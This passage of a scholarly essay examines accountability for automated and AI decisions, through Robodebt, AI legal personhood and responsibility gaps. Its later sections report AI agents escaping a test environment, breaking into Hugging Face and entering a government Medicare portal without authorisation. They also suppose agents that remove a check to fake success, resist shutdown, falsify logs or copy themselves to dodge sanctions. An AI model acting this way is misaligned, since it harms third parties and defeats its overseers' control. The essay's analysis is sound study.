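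Huq is less troubled by this. He observes that officials often act without giving reasons, as when the US Supreme Court declines to hear a case. He also argues that a machine decision does have human reasons behind it, which the designers supplied when they chose the data and the goal. Those reasons can explain to Marta why the agency looks at wage records, but not why it believed the records about her.

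### A right to a human decision

In response to these worries, Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Huq sets out to answer the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was denied federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake came to light only when one conscientious person looked into the result.

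Huq points out that no decision is purely a machine's, since people design the tool, choose the data and maintain the system. A right to a human decision must therefore mean a right to human judgement *after* the machine has classified someone. Huq considers several grounds for such a right and finds none sufficient.

Huq's main argument concerns errors across the whole population. A human reviewer may catch some of the machine's mistakes but will also overturn correct results, and in several studies of offenders' risk scores, human overrides made the predictions less accurate. Limiting review to people who have lost something doesn't solve this, because those who appeal will tend to have money or education, and some will lie. In a welfare system, a wrongly successful appeal takes money that could have gone to someone in need. Huq also doubts that review adds much where the law makes only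 a fixed list of facts relevant. If the data are poor, the agency should improve them for everyone instead of correcting one case at a time.

He also doesn't accept that a human decision is always more dignified. Explaining your finances to an official who dislikes you can be humiliating, and with a machine you at least avoid being judged. He tentatively suggests replacing the right in Article 22 with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", made by a tool that has sound training data, meets the standards of its industry, and respects due process, privacy and equality.

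Huq is persuasive about averages. His point about fixed lists of facts is weaker, because a system can apply the right rule without having the facts the rule requires. Marta's entitlement depends on what she earned. The agency's record shows double that amount, and a reviewer who looked at the payslips she has would find the correct figure. Huq would tell the agency to screen for duplicate records. This is good advice, but the agency first has to learn that duplicates exist, and he accepts that individual reviews may help to reveal faults in a system. His alternative could also be harder for Marta to use, because she would need experts and access to the model's data to show that the whole model is badly calibrated, but only two payslips to prove an error in her own case.

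Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, agrees that the right has failed, whether its purpose is accuracy or dignity. He wants the law to foster human agency by other means, since putting a human in the loop is no longer enough.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to late 2019, removed human checks to save money. Its software followed rigid business rules, according to passages of the official inquiry's report in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*, so it was much simpler than a model that learns from data. The scheme still ceded decisions to software, because people acquired debts without an official deciding their case.

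Before the RoboDebt scheme, the Department of Human Services compared the income that benefit recipients had declared with tax office records and selected about 20,000 files a year where an overpayment looked most likely. A compliance officer checked each file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked employers for more precise pay details. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), a blog post that quotes the inquiry's report at length, says that under the scheme the department would handle 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years almost entirely online, with as little staff involvement as possible. The government expected the budget package containing the measure to save 1.7 billion Australian dollars over five years.

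The system used income averaging. If a recipient didn't reply, or confirmed the tax office's figure, it spread the employer's total evenly over the period the employer had stated, often a whole year. But by law, entitlement depended on actual income in each fortnight. For example, someone might earn 1,000 dollars a fortnight for half a year, then claim benefits for the other half while earning nothing. Averaging her 13,000 dollars over 26 fortnights gives 500 dollars in every fortnight, including the 13 in which she had no income. The system could then treat part of her benefits as an overpayment and add a 10% penalty.

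Recipients had to prove the figures wrong, for periods going back as long as five years, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people online. In the 2015 pilots only about 40% of recipients had made contact, so the department could foresee that averaging would determine most cases. From September 2016 it sent 20,000 notifications a week, as many as the number of files it used to review in a year. By late January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging, 76% of those who had gone through the online system. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2023) observes that the letters gave no basis for the debts, so people couldn't tell whether the debts were wrong or unlawful.

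Ministers chose this delegation and could have revoked it. But the proposal that went to Cabinet didn't mention averaging, although government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law. By January 2017 the media were widely reporting debts that were demonstrably wrong, and the main welfare lobby had explained the fault to the minister in writing. The government attacked its critics and continued for almost three more years.

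The Royal Commission that investigated the scheme reported in July 2023 and called it "neither fair nor legal". IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes a passage of the Commission's report that calls removing the human element "a key factor in the harm it did". That finding needs qualifying, because averaging would have been just as wrong if officials had done it by hand, and in a 2015 version of the scheme they worked from the same tax data. On this point the case supports Huq, because Robodebt would plainly have failed Huq's standard of a well-calibrated system. But under the old procedure, officers looked for actual pay details before they raised a debt, and they could only handle a limited number of files. Without them, the scheme applied a bad rule to hundreds of thousands of people.

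In its recommendations on automation, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) asked for a clear path to review, plain-language explanations of how automated decisions work, and rules and algorithms that independent experts can examine. It also asked the government to consider giving a body the power to monitor and audit such systems. It did not ask for a human decision in every case. According to Services Australia, which now runs welfare payments, the government has accepted all the recommendations, at least in principle.

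Opinions differ on how much has changed. Carney, in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, thinks the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes of such schemes. An opinion piece in The New Daily (2026) claims that nothing has changed, and that a reviewer of a newer automated assessment can only order another one, which the system again decides. If that is accurate, someone in Marta's position could win her appeal and get the same score again, unless somebody had first removed the duplicate wages from her file.

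## Whether an AI system could itself be held responsible

Paragraph 36 rests on the assumption that only people and organisations can answer for what happened to Marta. Based on this assumption, UNESCO's member states advise governments in paragraph 68 to take into account, when regulating AI, that AI systems "should not be given legal personality themselves" and that ultimate responsibility must stay with a natural person (a human being) or a legal person. Legal personality is the status of having legal rights and duties. Humans have it, and so do companies, which can own property, sign contracts and go to court. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), no AI system has it yet.

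The clause on legal personality closes a loophole. If paragraph 68 only required a natural or legal person to be responsible, a parliament could comply by making the benefits model a legal person and passing responsibility to it.

UNESCO's rapporteur records a strong consensus among the negotiators for keeping the clause on legal personality, to uphold human oversight and determination. Japan commented that it was important to keep the discussion open, because there was no international consensus and the question might become relevant in future. The clause stayed, and the rapporteur included Japan's comment in the report. The adopted wording still leaves the question slightly open, since "should not" is weaker than the "must" in the other half of the sentence.

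Neither paragraph contains an argument for the rule. Several are available, and some of them apply only to the AI systems that exist now.

### Giving reasons

Under Bovens's definition, an accountable party must be able to explain and justify its conduct to a forum. One could argue that an AI system can't be accountable because it can't do this.

The second premise is true of the model that scored Marta's file. It produces a number, and the ombudsman can't ask it why it relied on the wage records. The premise is less obviously true of systems built on language models, which can answer questions at length and revise their answers when challenged. But it is hard to know whether those answers describe what led to the decision. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) includes plausible but wrong explanations among the failures that can occur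 when a rule conflicts with an AI agent's task. People also invent reasons after the event, and forums check their stories against documents and other witnesses. Engineers may one day build a system whose stated reasons are reliably its real ones, so this premise holds for present systems but not for every possible one.

The first premise is also too simple, because a company can't speak either and relies on its directors and lawyers to explain its conduct. An AI system could have a human representative too, but the ombudsman would then be questioning a person, as she does already.

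### Sanctions that matter

DeBardeleben's main argument is that people with authority know before they act that institutions can damage their futures if they misuse it, whereas a model has no career or professional standing to lose. Its operators can retrain it, restrict its tools or shut it down, but he regards these as engineering measures that give the model no stake in the outcome. If accountability requires such a stake, the model isn't accountable, however well it behaves.

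DeBardeleben's example is an incident in July 2026, when an AI agent escaped from a test environment at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions, which no human had directed step by step. He thinks people who say the model "went rogue" put accountability in the wrong place. OpenAI had told the system to pursue advanced hacking, reduced its tendency to refuse such tasks, and relied on containment that failed.

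He accepts that a future system might care about its reputation or continued operation, and that penalties might then deter it. But he doubts that building such a system would be safe, because it might conceal its defects or resist being switched off. So for future systems, the argument shows only that making sanctions work could be dangerous, not that it is impossible. For example, if the ombudsman's penalties could deter the benefits agency's model, the model would also have a reason to falsify the log.

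*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) points out that, besides deterring, sanctions can take a faulty system out of use, correct its behaviour, or satisfy people's need for justice after a harm. None of these requires the system to mind being sanctioned. But switching off a model looks much like taking a faulty lift out of service, which doesn't hold the lift to account.

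It can also be hard to decide what to sanction. An AI agent might shed its identity more easily than a human could, by copying itself and obtaining new credentials. Leibo and his co-authors compare this to a "phoenix company", which a failed firm's owners set up to escape its debts. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) also raises the questions of which copy would be the legal person if a model ran in many copies at once, and whose obligations would survive if two systems merged. A register of AI agents could settle some of these questions by decree, as company registers do for businesses.

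### Understanding and consciousness

Moral blame seems to require more than a fear of penalties. On one common view, a person deserves blame only if she could understand what she was doing and why it was wrong. If such understanding requires consciousness, and AI systems aren't conscious, they can't deserve blame.

The claim that no current AI system is conscious is plausible, though there is no agreed test for consciousness. Extending the claim to every possible system would require a theory that rules out conscious machines in principle, and no such theory is generally accepted.

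The link between responsibility and consciousness is also disputed. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Christian List (2021) rejects it, arguing that AI systems, like companies, might under certain conditions qualify as responsible moral agents. He thinks consciousness matters to a different question, whether a system has a stronger moral status of its own. Anyone who holds that responsibility requires consciousness has to accept that when a company poisons a river, only the people in it can be to blame, not the company itself. That position is consistent, and List cites two philosophers, Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä, who deny moral responsibility to both robots and groups.

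This argument has little force in law, because companies can owe damages even though they have no feelings. At most, it supports paragraph 36 as a statement about moral responsibility.

### A shield for makers and users

The last argument applies whatever AI systems are like. People decide to build and use a system, and they profit from it. If the law makes the system liable in their place, anyone it harms can claim only what the system owns, which is whatever those people chose to give it. The makers and users could therefore limit in advance how much they would pay for harm. *Operational Agency* (2026) reports this warning from critics of AI personhood, and proposes that courts instead trace liability back to the persons whose choices the system carries out.

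Company law has produced similar cases. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton*, decided in New York in 1966, a taxi owner had divided his cabs among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance. A pedestrian injured by one of the cabs sued the owner personally, and the court held that the claim, as framed, was insufficient.

Air Canada suggested to a Canadian tribunal that its website chatbot, which had misinformed a passenger about fares, was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal disagreed, and *Law at the Speed of AI* treats the case, *Moffatt v Air Canada*, as a direct refusal to give AI that status.

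Some American legislators want laws that would prevent AI systems from being held responsible. Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026) describes a bill by Cody Maynard, a Republican state representative, who wants to stop companies from blaming AI for accidents such as self-driving car crashes. Other states, including Idaho and Utah, have passed or considered similar laws. But even if an AI system isn't a person, a company can still blame it, for instance by arguing that it acted on its own in a way nobody could have foreseen. In California, however, defendants can no longer plead that an AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to the National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026).

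The objection would apply even to a wise and conscious machine. Unlike the other arguments, though, it only opposes holding the machine liable instead of people. If Marta could sue the agency as well as the model, the model's liability would no longer shield the agency.

### List's comparison with companies

The best argument that an AI system could be responsible starts with companies, which the law already holds responsible. List argues that some organised groups are agents in their own right. An entity passes his test if it represents how things are, represents how it would like them to be, and can act on both. Economists and political scientists can't explain what firms and states do without ascribing such beliefs and goals to them. Sophisticated AI systems can pass the same test.

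He illustrates the value of group responsibility with the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found the ferry company sloppy throughout, but the courts held no one responsible to a degree that seemed to match the harm. The law focused on individual guilt, while much of the failure lay in the organisation. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, takes the general point to support civil and even criminal liability for companies.

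According to List, responsibility for an AI system's actions doesn't always come back to the humans who design, own and operate it. People are responsible for those actions only through the roles they played, such as operating the system, authorising its use or designing it. They may all have been careful, and their combined responsibility may be less than that of a person who had done the same thing, which leaves a responsibility gap. Similarly, parents shape their children but don't normally answer for what their adult children do.

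List's argument might cover an AI agent that ran the whole payments office, but it doesn't cover the model that scored Marta's file. He leaves out systems with limited capacities, some of which he regards as advanced tools, and a program that turns records into a probability hardly has goals.

Even such an agent differs from a company because, as List acknowledges, humans *make up* a company but typically only cause an AI system to exist. He does not think this threatens his argument, and it may even make the AI system a more independent agent. But it weakens the comparison, because it also makes the AI system a worse target for sanctions. A fine on the ferry company costs its shareholders money and may lead to managers losing their jobs, and the managers can change how the ships are run. A fine on an AI system that nobody owns has no such effect on anyone. If somebody does own the system,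 the owner can be fined instead.

List would permit autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers had built them to function as moral agents, or if an arrangement existed to transfer liability to someone else. A published reply, *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, objects that the demand for moral AI is too onerous, because it is technically difficult to meet and there are other ways to check a system's quality. It also argues that transfer agreements can fill responsibility gaps only by applying norms of group responsibility that have a separate justification. If so, List's second option depends on ordinary rules about organisations and doesn't require the AI system to bear any responsibility.

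### Electronic persons

The European Parliament's resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (February 2017) made legal personality for machines a political question. It asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to consider several ways of compensating people for damage by robots. One was to give at least the most sophisticated robots, "in the long run", the legal status of "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they caused. The Parliament was concerned that the traditional rules might not identify anyone who had to pay when a robot made autonomous decisions.

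The proposal was more cautious than the phrase "electronic persons" suggests. The same paragraph also lists compulsory insurance, compensation funds and a public register. The annex, which sets out what the European Parliament wanted in the future law, includes insurance and a fund but not electronic personality. Elsewhere in the resolution, the Parliament accepted that, at least for the present, responsibility "must lie with a human and not a robot". It also suggested that the more autonomous a robot was, and the longer its training, the greater its trainer's responsibility should be.

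In 2019, *Operational Agency* reports, an EU expert group cautioned against creating a separate legal personality for AI and recommended attributing liability to existing natural or legal persons. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) summarises work by the scholar Baeyaert, who observes that the EU has since withdrawn the proposal for AI personality, although the Parliament had only asked the Commission to study it. Baeyaert prefers a limited recognition of AI in particular fields, with humans ultimately liable. According to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, there are arguably enough legal persons involved already, namely the AI companies.

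The concern that electronic personhood would shield people from liability also applies to another item on the Parliament's list, which would have limited the liability of manufacturers, programmers, owners and users who paid into a compensation fund. That limit could exist without electronic persons.

A government could also follow paragraph 68 fully and still have an AI system acting through a legal person. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites Shawn Bayern's 2016 argument that existing statutes let a limited liability company's operating agreement give legal effect to what an algorithm does. The algorithm could then direct the company. Such a company would also count among the "existing legal entities" of paragraph 35. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) opposes creating new kinds of legal person but would accept corporate structures for AI systems, provided that any limit on liability was transparent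 and subject to the usual rules for companies.

### Ships, rivers and ownerless agents

Leibo, Vezhnevets and their co-authors, who work at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies confer for practical reasons and can separate. They don't try to establish whether an AI system really is a person. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 without claiming that it was conscious. A society could similarly make an AI system liable to sanctions without giving it a vote.

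Leibo and colleagues take their closest model for holding an AI system responsible from maritime law, which lets a claimant sue a ship itself because its owner may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies. If no owner comes forward to satisfy the claim, a court can have the ship sold to pay it. They imagine an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner's death. If the agent then caused harm, there would be no owner to sue, but a court could seize its money or stop its software from running.

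One proposal for AI agents that have owners is based on Roman law. A slave owner could give a slave a fund for doing business, the *peculium*, and the owner's liability was limited to the value of the fund. A "digital peculium" would be capital or insurance registered for an AI agent to cover damage it might do.

They also consider a simpler rule requiring every AI system to have a responsible person or company behind it. They think this rule would fail if that sponsor died or hid, and that owners might escape liability by saying they couldn't have foreseen what their agent did. Strict liability, which requires proof of damage and its cause but not of fault, would meet the objection about foresight without making the agent a legal person.

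Leibo and his co-authors' case is strongest for agents without an identifiable owner, because the agent's liability would not displace anyone else's. Even so, a court might be able to seize an abandoned agent's money without calling the agent a person. The analogy with ships is also limited, because a ship is a valuable object in one place, while a copy of an AI agent may be worth nothing and have duplicates elsewhere. Leibo and his co-authors therefore suggest registering agents, requiring deposits that an agent would forfeit for violations, and having the companies that supply the underlying models refuse service to sanctioned agents. They note that these companies are few and identifiable. The scheme thus relies on companies that the law can already reach.

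### Replacing or adding

Suppose Marta's government ignored paragraph 68 and made the benefits model a legal person with a fund of 2 million euros. A faulty payroll update leads the model to stop 5,000 households' payments of 600 euros a month, and by the time the agency notices two months later, the households have lost 6 million euros. If they can claim only from the model, each gets 400 of the 1,200 euros it is owed, and the agency pays nothing. If the agency must pay whatever the fund doesn't cover, every household gets the full amount.

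In the second arrangement, the model's liability adds to the agency's. This may help claimants by giving them a fund that pays before anyone has worked out how to divide the cost between the agency and the supplier. An insurance policy could do the same without making the model a legal person, so the arrangement gives Marta's government little reason to depart from UNESCO's advice.

Neither arrangement provides accountability. The fund could repay Marta in full without anyone explaining why the agency had failed to screen for duplicate wage records. The ombudsman would still have to ask the head of payments, who could change the procedure and could lose her job over the failure.

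This would remain true even if a future system gave honest reasons and had something to lose. If an AI system could replace the director's junior clerk in every respect, the director would still have to justify putting it in charge, just as she would have to justify putting the clerk in charge. The claim in paragraph 36 that an AI system can never replace *ultimate* human responsibility therefore doesn't depend on machines being incapable of responsibility. The advice against legal personality in paragraph 68 is easier to question, because a legal personality that only added to human liability would be consistent with that claim.

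## Whether a responsible person can always be found

A director who can justify letting the model decide may still face a case in which nobody did anything wrong. Even if no one at the agency or the supplier had ever seen an employer file the same wages twice, the supplier had tested thoroughly, and the head of payments had read every page of the report, Marta would still lose her housing support. Under paragraph 35, it should be possible to attribute responsibility to a person or an organisation even then. Philosophers have argued for more than twenty years about whether this can be done in such a case.

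### The argument for a gap

Andreas Matthias gave the problem its name in *The responsibility gap*, an article from 2004. He began with ordinary machines. The maker of a lift specifies how it will behave if the owner follows the manual. If the lift fails anyway, the maker is responsible, and if the owner ignored the manual, the owner is. Matthias argued that learning systems upset this arrangement, roughly as follows:

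1. It is fair to hold a person responsible for what a machine does only if she had some control over it and could foresee what it might do.
2. Nobody writes the rules that a learning system follows. The system forms them from data, usually in a shape that people can't read, and some systems keep changing them in use.
3. Makers and operators therefore can't predict everything the system will do, and may be unable to intervene in time.
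4. Some of the harm it causes will come from behaviour that nobody controlled or could foresee.
5. It would be unfair to hold anyone responsible for that harm.

Matthias thought it unrealistic to expect societies to give up such machines, so he expected them to face the gap.

Three years later, in *Killer Robots*, Robert Sparrow applied the argument to an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The designers may have warned the army that this could happen, and a machine that chooses for itself will sometimes choose what they never intended. The commander ordered the mission, but is less responsible for the choice of targets the more freely the weapon makes it. The weapon itself can't suffer a punishment. Sparrow objected to such weapons because he thought somebody must be answerable for deaths in war, but the same difficulty in finding a responsible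 person could arise in a hospital or a benefits office.

Much depends on what a person has to foresee. The supplier of Marta's model could not have predicted her score of 0.94, but it could test the finished model on thousands of old files before selling it. If an agency knows from such tests that 4% of decisions will be wrong, it has foreseen wrongful stops, though not who they will affect. The gap is then limited to harm of a kind that no reasonable person would have expected. A wrongful stop caused by duplicate wages might be such a harm the first time it happens, but not the second time.

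### Many hands and four gaps

Eight years before Matthias, Helen Nissenbaum's *Accountability in a Computerized Society* described a different obstacle, the problem of many hands, which Bovens also discusses. One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. The software had faults, but the manufacturer had also left out hardware safety locks that earlier models had, and it was slow to believe the hospitals' reports. There was plenty of fault, but it was hard to determine who was responsible for what.

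Many hands can also produce the kind of responsibility gap Matthias describes. Even with perfect records, an investigator might find that the payroll company, the supplier and the agency each made a mistake too small to justify blaming them for an eviction.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that people use the term "responsibility gap" for several problems, which have legal and organisational causes as well as technical ones. The table applies their division of these problems to the benefits agency.

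| Gap | Who is missing | At the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame for the harm | Everybody took reasonable care |
| Moral accountability | People who understand the system well enough to explain their own part | The caseworker on the phone has no idea why Marta's score was 0.94 |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain the decision to citizens or a forum | The ombudsman asks how the model works, and the supplier calls it a trade secret |
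| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and can carry it out | Screening for duplicate records is nobody's job |

Matthias's argument is mainly about culpability. An agency can deal with the other gaps without deciding whether anyone deserves blame. It can require the supplier by contract to open the model to the ombudsman, and assign a named employee to look for faulty records.

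### The choice to deploy

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich rejects the claim about control. He argues that commanders do control whether an autonomous weapon inflicts harm, and that superiors can be responsible because they are in command. By the same reasoning, the head of payments controlled whether the model stopped any payments, since she could have left it switched off.

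This seems right about control, but it doesn't address whether the person could have foreseen the harm. A careful driver also chooses to drive, but if a child runs out between parked cars and she can't brake in time, most people wouldn't blame her, though they would expect her to stop, help and explain what happened. Similarly, Marta can question whoever chose to deploy the model, but whether that person deserves blame depends on what they knew at the time and what precautions they took.

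Daniel Tigard goes further in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021). He regards responsibility as a flexible process that people can extend to new technology, even to the machines themselves. People probably will find someone or something to hold responsible after most disasters. But Matthias was asking whether holding them responsible would be fair, and a flexible process can still be unfair.

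### Accepting responsibility in advance

Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens offered another reply in 2015. In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, they proposed that a person of sufficiently high standing could volunteer beforehand to take responsibility for an autonomous weapon, even for acts connected to her only by this agreement.

An official who signs for an AI system can take on duties to answer questions, apologise and repair the damage if it causes harm, but her signature can't make her blameworthy for an event she could not foresee, just as a father who promises to pay for a broken window hasn't broken it. The value of her promise depends on her authority. An agency's director can delay the launch, demand more tests and find the money for repayments. A junior clerk who signs the same form can do none of that, so the clerk's signature only gives people someone to blame.

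Under strict liability, the law assigns the duty to pay whether or not anyone accepts it. Keepers of dangerous animals are a traditional example. The European Union's Product Liability Directive of 2024 extends a rule of this type to software. Injured people must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused their damage. The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. It doesn't cover Marta's loss, which is money the agency owed her, so she would have to rely on her entitlement to the benefit itself.

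### Gaps that might be welcome

John Danaher doubts that people should want to close every responsibility gap. In *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), he discusses decisions in which every option leaves some moral wrong behind. If two patients need the last ventilator, the doctor who chooses may carry the guilt for years, or may escape it by pretending the choice was easy. Delegating the choice to a machine could spare people this burden.

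That relief is less attractive if somebody could have prevented the dilemma. A hospital may be short of ventilators because its managers ignored warnings, and a machine that picks the patient makes it easier to forget their failure. Drawing lots would also spare the doctor, but the hospital would still have to defend using them. Danaher's argument is compatible with UNESCO's rule on responsibility if it relieves only the doctor of blame and the hospital still answers for the arrangement. Paragraph 36 creates a separate difficulty, though, because choosing between two patients is a life and death decision.

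### What "always possible" requires

"Attributing" responsibility can mean finding out who was responsible all along, or assigning responsibility to someone. A government can't promise to find a culprit after every harm, because there may not be one, but it can ensure by law that some person or organisation always has a duty to explain, correct and compensate.

The wording of paragraph 35 fits assignment better, because member states can make such arrangements and attribution should be possible at every stage of a system's life cycle, including before any harm has occurred. The word "ethical" is awkward, since a statute cannot make a person blameworthy, but it can attach duties to a position, and a person who neglects those duties is then open to blame in the ordinary way.

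Finding out who was responsible also depends on having assigned duties beforehand. The ombudsman can find out who ignored a warning only if somebody had the job of keeping the test reports. The benefits agency could list these duties on one page of a public register. The head of payments would answer for the threshold and the decision to use the model, the supplier would answer for the tests, and a named deputy could suspend the overnight run. The agency would pay claimants first and settle with the supplier afterwards. If nobody foresaw the duplicate wages, there may still be no culprit, but Marta would know whom to call and who has to repay her.

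### One authorisation, thousands of acts

Such a page suits a model that makes one kind of decision, but an AI agent receives a goal and works out the steps itself. If the agency tells an agent to recover overpayments, it might spend the weekend comparing records and writing to employers, then send Marta's landlord a letter asking what rent she pays. The head of payments approved the goal but not the letter, and she may not hear of it until Marta complains.

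The number of steps changes what an operator ought to expect. The agent that attacked Hugging Face took about 17,600. Say that each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being something the operator would have forbidden, and that these chances are independent. The probability of at least one forbidden act is then

1 − 0.9999^17,600 ≈ 0.83

Nobody could tell which act would be harmful, but an operator who knew these figures could hardly claim to be surprised when one was. Matthias's premise about foresight would hold for individual acts but not for the whole run. In practice, operators can only guess at the rate, especially for kinds of harm that no test has yet produced.

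This is why precautions matter more than approval of the goal. DeBardeleben imagines an agent assigned to rescue a failed physics simulation on a supercomputer. It could make the job finish by removing the check that reveals the failure, and the scientists would receive a false result from a rescue they had authorised. He argues that an organisation's liability must be reflected beforehand in preventive controls and in evidence that people can review later, and that the process proposing an action should not be the only one to approve and audit it. The controls should be stricter the more an agent can change and the harder its changes are to undo.

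Some people who work with agents reason similarly. *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (van Heesch, Zimmermann and Kohls, 2026) reports a discussion in which 22 software practitioners and researchers broadly agreed that accountability stays with humans. One participant would accept work without fully understanding it if the possible damage had known limits. The group also worried about "cognitive debt", in which people gradually lose their understanding of their own systems as they accept an AI's decisions. This can lead to the moral accountability gap, in which a person has agreed to answer for a system but can no longer explain it. The participants were a small group of volunteers at one conference, so the discussion is evidence of how some specialists think, not of how companies behave.

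Responsibility is harder to attribute when agents pass work to other agents. The agency's agent might give its letters to an agent at a translation firm, which uses another company's agent to look up addresses. If a letter about Marta's debts reaches a stranger, each operator can truthfully say that its agent passed on a reasonable request. This is the problem of many hands again, except that the chain can form in seconds, with no contract or meeting to document it. Leibo and colleagues add that when an agent runs on open-source code from developers all over the world, it may be practically impossible to trace the harm to any one of them.

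However, somebody usually started the first agent. A government could make that person or organisation liable to outsiders for the whole chain and let them recover their costs from the others involved. Employers are already liable for their employees in much the same way. But courts normally ask first whether the employee committed a wrong, and an AI agent without legal personality can't legally commit one, so legislators would probably have to write a specific rule for this.

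### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Canberra time, an AI agent at OpenAI got into non-public files on an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November. These pages make up much of the public record. The agent was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then gained access to Services Australia's statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told Services Australia that it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information.

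OpenAI had authorised a research task and the conditions in which the agent carried it out. Services Australia had opened a public page for looking up statistics, but nobody had authorised the agent to go beyond that page. Edison, in *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable*, quotes OpenAI as saying the model took actions "that we had not authorised it to take". That may be accurate, but it is a weak excuse because the company chose to run an agent with fewer safeguards where it could reach other people's computers.

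Australian ministers called it "a rogue AI agent", the kind of phrase DeBardeleben objects to. In comments the Science Media Centre collected on the Hugging Face attack, the computer scientist Albert Zomaya adds that the phrase suggests the system has a mind or motive of its own.

It is harder to say whether anyone at OpenAI deserves blame for the access itself. The attack on Hugging Face came a month later, so the company could not yet have learned from it. Little is public about who approved the run or what the staff knew in June about how this agent tended to behave.

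Responsibility for the delay in reporting the incident is much easier to assign. OpenAI found the incident while reviewing past runs after the Hugging Face attack, and its security team had recorded it by 12 August. The company told Services Australia on 10 September, 29 days after that date and 83 days after the access, by writing to an email address for tip-offs from the public. Agency staff noticed the message the following afternoon and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office learned of it nine days after the email. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) cites a Guardian report that OpenAI used AI to help write the email. But OpenAI's staff were responsible for when and where it was sent, and the unpredictability of AI did not prevent them from sending it sooner.

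Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then made the breach public. He said the investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

### The October hearing and the proposed offence

The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reported that OpenAI apologised publicly on 29 September and announced an Australian task force. On 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary committee in Sydney. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reported that Sam Altman, who heads the company, had declined to attend.

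Kwon admitted that OpenAI's models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not directed to", according to an opening statement quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Jason Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026). He said this should not have happened and called the company's response "not good enough". Committee members asked why OpenAI had not gone straight to ministers. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he replied that staff had seen the matter as technical and wanted to reach their technical counterparts. OpenAI would now notify those affected at once, even before it fully understood an incident. It had also begun to monitor training runs in real time, which Kwon said had allowed it to warn the New South Wales government of another breach within 48 hours.

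In Bovens's terms, the committee was a forum, and Kwon explained his company's conduct and took questions on it. Consequences were less evident. Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026) reported that the government had said in September that its inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. The federal police later told parliament that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. There was also no clear duty to notify the authorities. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and its rival Anthropic acknowledged to parliament that they had been free to choose whether to do so,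 and said they would welcome a law requiring it.

On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review but did not publish the findings, so Australians can't yet judge its explanation of why nobody in government noticed the breach. No learning system caused this gap in public accountability. One recommendation is to consider mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a fixed time. Another, which Bot Mutiny quotes, asks officials to explore a "failure to prevent" offence for a company whose AI model engages in harmful conduct, if the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". The government plans to introduce AI legislation in 2027.

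An offence of this kind would answer much of Matthias's argument. A prosecutor would have to prove only that the company had neglected reasonable precautions, not that anybody foresaw the agent's visit to the Medicare portal. Australia has used the same approach against foreign bribery since 2024. A company commits an offence if someone acting for it bribes a foreign official, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent this. Reasonable precautions will be harder to define for AI agents because the failures are new, and Edison notes that the government has not yet defined how much knowledge or negligence a company must have shown.

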